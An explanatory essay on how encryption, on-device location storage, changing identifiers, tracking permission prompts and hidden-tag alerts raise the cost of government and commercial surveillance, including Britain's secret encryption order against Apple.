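Most online services encrypt their customers' data but keep the key. A government that wants the messages of 10,000 customers can send the company one order, and including each additional customer costs almost nothing.

End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries messages from reading them. Each phone generates a secret key that never leaves it and publishes a matching public key. Both phones can then work out the same shared key, each by combining its own secret key with the other's public key, and they use it to lock and unlock messages. An observer who wants the messages therefore has to get into one of the phones.

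In 2016 The New York Times published prices from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells governments software for hacking phones. The first ten phones cost $650,000 plus a $500,000 installation fee, and another 100 cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. That is 1/23 of the cost of tailing someone with five cars for a month, but about 270 times the cost of Sprint's tracking service. At $8,000 each, hacking 340 million phones would cost $2.7 trillion, about 27 times what the United States spends on intelligence in a year.

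Besides price, the risk of discovery limits phone hacking. A flaw that opens one phone opens every similar phone, but each attack gives someone a chance to notice the flaw and fix it. If one attack in 1,000 led to discovery (an invented rate), a flaw would have a 90% chance of surviving 100 attacks, a 25% chance of surviving 1,400 and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. In 2019, attackers used NSO's software against about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp before WhatsApp's engineers found and fixed the flaw. Governments can still hack people who interest them, but the risk of losing the flaw gives them reason to limit their targets.

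Encryption doesn't hide who talks to whom or when, which is what the NSA's phone records program collected. A service can reduce that exposure only by keeping less data. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates when an account was created and last connected.

### Location history that stays on the phone

Google applied a similar idea when it moved location records onto phones. Until then, a geofence warrant required it to search almost all of 592 million accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *Supreme Court to decide whether geofence warrants are constitutional* (2026).

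Before the change, Google could only fight geofence warrants one at a time. The Record's *Google urges Supreme Court to strike down geofence warrants as unconstitutional* reports that Google objected to more than 3,000 of them. One of those warrants covered more than 1,000 people inside the Islamic Center of New Mexico.

Apple's experience suggests how much it matters where location data is stored. Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s* reports that Apple, which stores no such data, received 13 geofence warrants in the first half of 2022, while Google received 11,554 in 2020. Even if Apple's figure is doubled to cover a full year, Google received more than 400 times as many.

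Police could turn to another collector of location data, but they need one that covers a large share of the people in an area. Only about a third of Google's account holders had switched on Location History, so a search of that data for a lone robber would find him at most about one time in three. If a company covered 3% of phones, a search of its data would find him about one time in 33. ACLU of Florida's *Celebrating Important Victory Ongoing Fight Against Reverse Warrants* notes that no other known collector has Google's reach and predicts that such warrants will therefore decline.

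Phone carriers have that reach, but their records are less precise. The cell-site records in *Carpenter* placed a phone only within an area roughly 5 to 150 times as large as the circle in *Chatrie*, so police who used such records instead would sweep in many more bystanders. Police can also demand or buy location data from other apps. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) lists Instagram, Tinder and Candy Crush among those that can collect it.

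Storing the history on the phone is also less convenient for its owner. Google warns that deleting a visit on one device doesn't delete it on others, so if someone erases a clinic visit from their phone, the record may remain on their tablet.

### Identifiers that change

A phone searching for Wi-Fi broadcasts an address. For years that address was permanent, so anyone with a cheap receiver could recognize the phone when it came back. In 2013 an advertising company put such receivers in recycling bins in London, until the City of London told it to stop. Apple began using random addresses during these searches in 2014. iPhones and Android phones now also use a different address for each network by default.

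How well random Wi-Fi addresses protect phones from tracking depends on technical details. In 2017, researchers at the US Naval Academy found a flaw in Wi-Fi chips that let them track every phone they tested, even when the phone used random addresses.

Movements can also give a person away. If a phone changes its identifier every midnight, a trail that ends at a house on Monday and a trail that starts there on Tuesday probably belong to the same person. Changing the identifier in a crowd works better. If ten similar phones change theirs together in a station, an observer has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which new identifier belongs to which old one. After three such changes, the chance of still following the right phone is one in 1,000, though the observer can find the trail again if the owner then goes home.

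Mobile networks are harder to redesign because, as Kamp points out, they have to locate each phone, though they may not need to identify its owner. In 2021 Paul Schmitt and Barath Raghavan described a network in which a phone uses an anonymous token to prove that its owner has paid. The carrier could still route calls and data, but it could not link the phone's location to a name. No major carrier has adopted the design, and carriers that must identify their customers by law could not easily do so.

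### Asking before an app tracks

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission to track users. If someone refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps.

Most people refused to be tracked. The analytics firm Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking after a year. Other firms reported higher figures, partly because they counted only people who had seen the prompt. Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, or roughly 8%. Meta opposed the prompt, but it probably would not have alarmed its own investors if the effect were small.

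Location prompts had already had a similar effect. In 2019 Apple began showing people when an app had been tracking their location in the background and asking whether to let it continue. Digiday reported that seven in ten of the iPhone users one advertising firm followed had installed the new software within six weeks, and that 80% of those had stopped background tracking. That is about 56% of the users the firm followed.

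These prompts make tracking less complete without stopping it. Researchers at the University of Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the 2021 change and found that most still contained tracking code. Some apps combined details of the phone to recognize it without the advertising identifier. Gravy Analytics was still gathering signals from about a billion phones years after both changes. A broker can use a partial sample to see which shops are busy, but the sample is less reliable for finding one particular person.

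### Alerts for hidden tags

Apple's AirTag shows how one protection can weaken another. If its Bluetooth identifier never changed, strangers could follow the owner by following the tag. But if it changed every few minutes, someone with a tag hidden in her bag would never learn that the same one had been with her all day. Apple compromises by changing the identifier about every 15 minutes when the tag is near its owner, but only once a day when they are apart. An iPhone that keeps detecting the same unfamiliar tag can warn its user. Since 2024, Apple and Google have shared a standard, so Android phones can warn about AirTags too.

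The alerts do reach some victims. In 2022 Vice obtained 150 police reports that mentioned AirTags, and in 50 of them women had called the police after their phones warned them. Police reports can't show how many people received no warning.

That year the security researcher Fabian Bräunlein built a copy of the tag that switched identifiers every 30 seconds, and it tracked a volunteer for more than five days without setting off an alert. A stalker without his skills can buy a small GPS tracker with its own mobile connection, which the alerts don't cover. In the earlier model of a watcher's choice, alerts raise the chance of being caught only for people who use ordinary tags, and they don't raise the price of the device.

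### What people show in public

Encryption can't hide a person's face on the street, and covering the face helps only until recognition software improves. In July 2020 NIST found that masks raised the error rates of the best programs from about 0.3% to between 5% and 50%. By the end of the year some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. People also have recognizable walks. The Chinese company Watrix claimed in 2018 that its software could identify people by their gait from 50 meters away, even when it couldn't see their faces.

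Unlike a face, a license plate number could in principle be changed, because the state assigns it. But only the government could order this, and it would have to keep a list of which car had which number. Police with access to that list could track cars as easily as before.

Technical design can do more to limit access to recordings than to hide people's faces from cameras. Ring has offered end-to-end encryption for its doorbell cameras since 2021, so police who want footage from a customer who uses it must go to the owner instead of the company. The encryption is off by default and disables several features. Police departments have no reason to use encryption that would lock them out of footage from their own cameras.

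### Who sets the defaults

Apple and Google supply the software for nearly every smartphone, so a few engineers can change the privacy of billions of people without a vote, and can later undo the change. *Google's Location Data Policy Update*, by the Washington privacy group EPIC, notes that Google had failed to keep promises it made about location data in 2022 before it announced on-device storage in December 2023. The change took until July 2025.

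Competitors and governments press companies to reverse such decisions. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it applied its tracking prompt, and that October Apple warned it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan for end-to-end encryption of its customers' backups after the FBI complained. Apple eventually offered this encryption in December 2022 as Advanced Data Protection, and within about two years Britain had issued an order against it.

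### The British order to Apple

The order is a technical capability notice, which can require a company to change its services so that the authorities can get data. When a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most of their iCloud data exist only on their devices, so Apple can't unlock that data even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK. It said it had never built a backdoor and that 15 kinds of iCloud data would keep end-to-end encryption.

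People who had switched the feature on earlier still had it in September 2026, according to MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026). Apple doesn't hold their keys, so it couldn't simply switch the protection off for them.

The British government then came under pressure from Washington, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, dismissed Apple's first challenge after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The tribunal's latest judgment sets out this history (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

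On 19 November the judges ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served the notice. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their finding that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized briefings to newspapers about the notice. Its content remains secret for now, and the judges haven't decided whether it is lawful. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue, among other things, that the power doesn't extend to interception outside the UK or to regulating the security a company offers its customers.

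*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the government's position that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. The government compares this to a judge authorizing a search of a home or a car, and says it never has direct access to a company's systems. The comparison is fair for one suspect, but the notice affected the security available to everyone in the country, as if a warrant for one house required builders to leave every house easy to enter.

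The notice also shows how easily a government can undo a design. Investigators no longer need to hack the phone of a British suspect who missed the chance to switch the feature on. They can read the suspect's iCloud data by sending Apple a lawful request. But most customers had never switched the feature on, so the notice removed an option more than it changed current practice.

### If the mathematics weakens

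Encryption is expensive to defeat only while the underlying mathematical problem stays hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement reporting that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

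The statement implies that services relying on some older methods should replace them soon, but not that anyone can now read encrypted messages in bulk or that end-to-end encryption has failed. It doesn't name the affected methods. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the findings weaken those methods or break them completely.

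According to an NSA notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and moving to new encryption standards doesn't protect copies already recorded. Anyone who sends a message that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore relying on the mathematics behind its encryption remaining unbroken for that long.

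### Which tracking design can price out

Technical design limits tracking best when a service can do its job without anyone but its users reading the data. A messaging company doesn't need to read the messages it delivers, and a map app can show people where they have been without its maker keeping a copy of that history. For data like this, design can raise the cost of tracking one more person from almost nothing to thousands of dollars, which ends tracking of the whole population but still allows tracking of chosen suspects.

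Technical design does much less to limit tracking when other people's equipment collects the data. A carrier needs to locate phones, a shop's camera films whoever walks in, and a plate reader records numbers that drivers must display. Engineers can change these systems only if the owners agree, and they are often the people doing the tracking. Cities that want fewer records of cars or faces have to remove the cameras or delete the recordings.

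Companies have made most of the effective changes voluntarily. A legislature could make them harder to reverse by requiring location history to stay on the phone. The British notice shows that a government can also use its power over product design to preserve its access to data.
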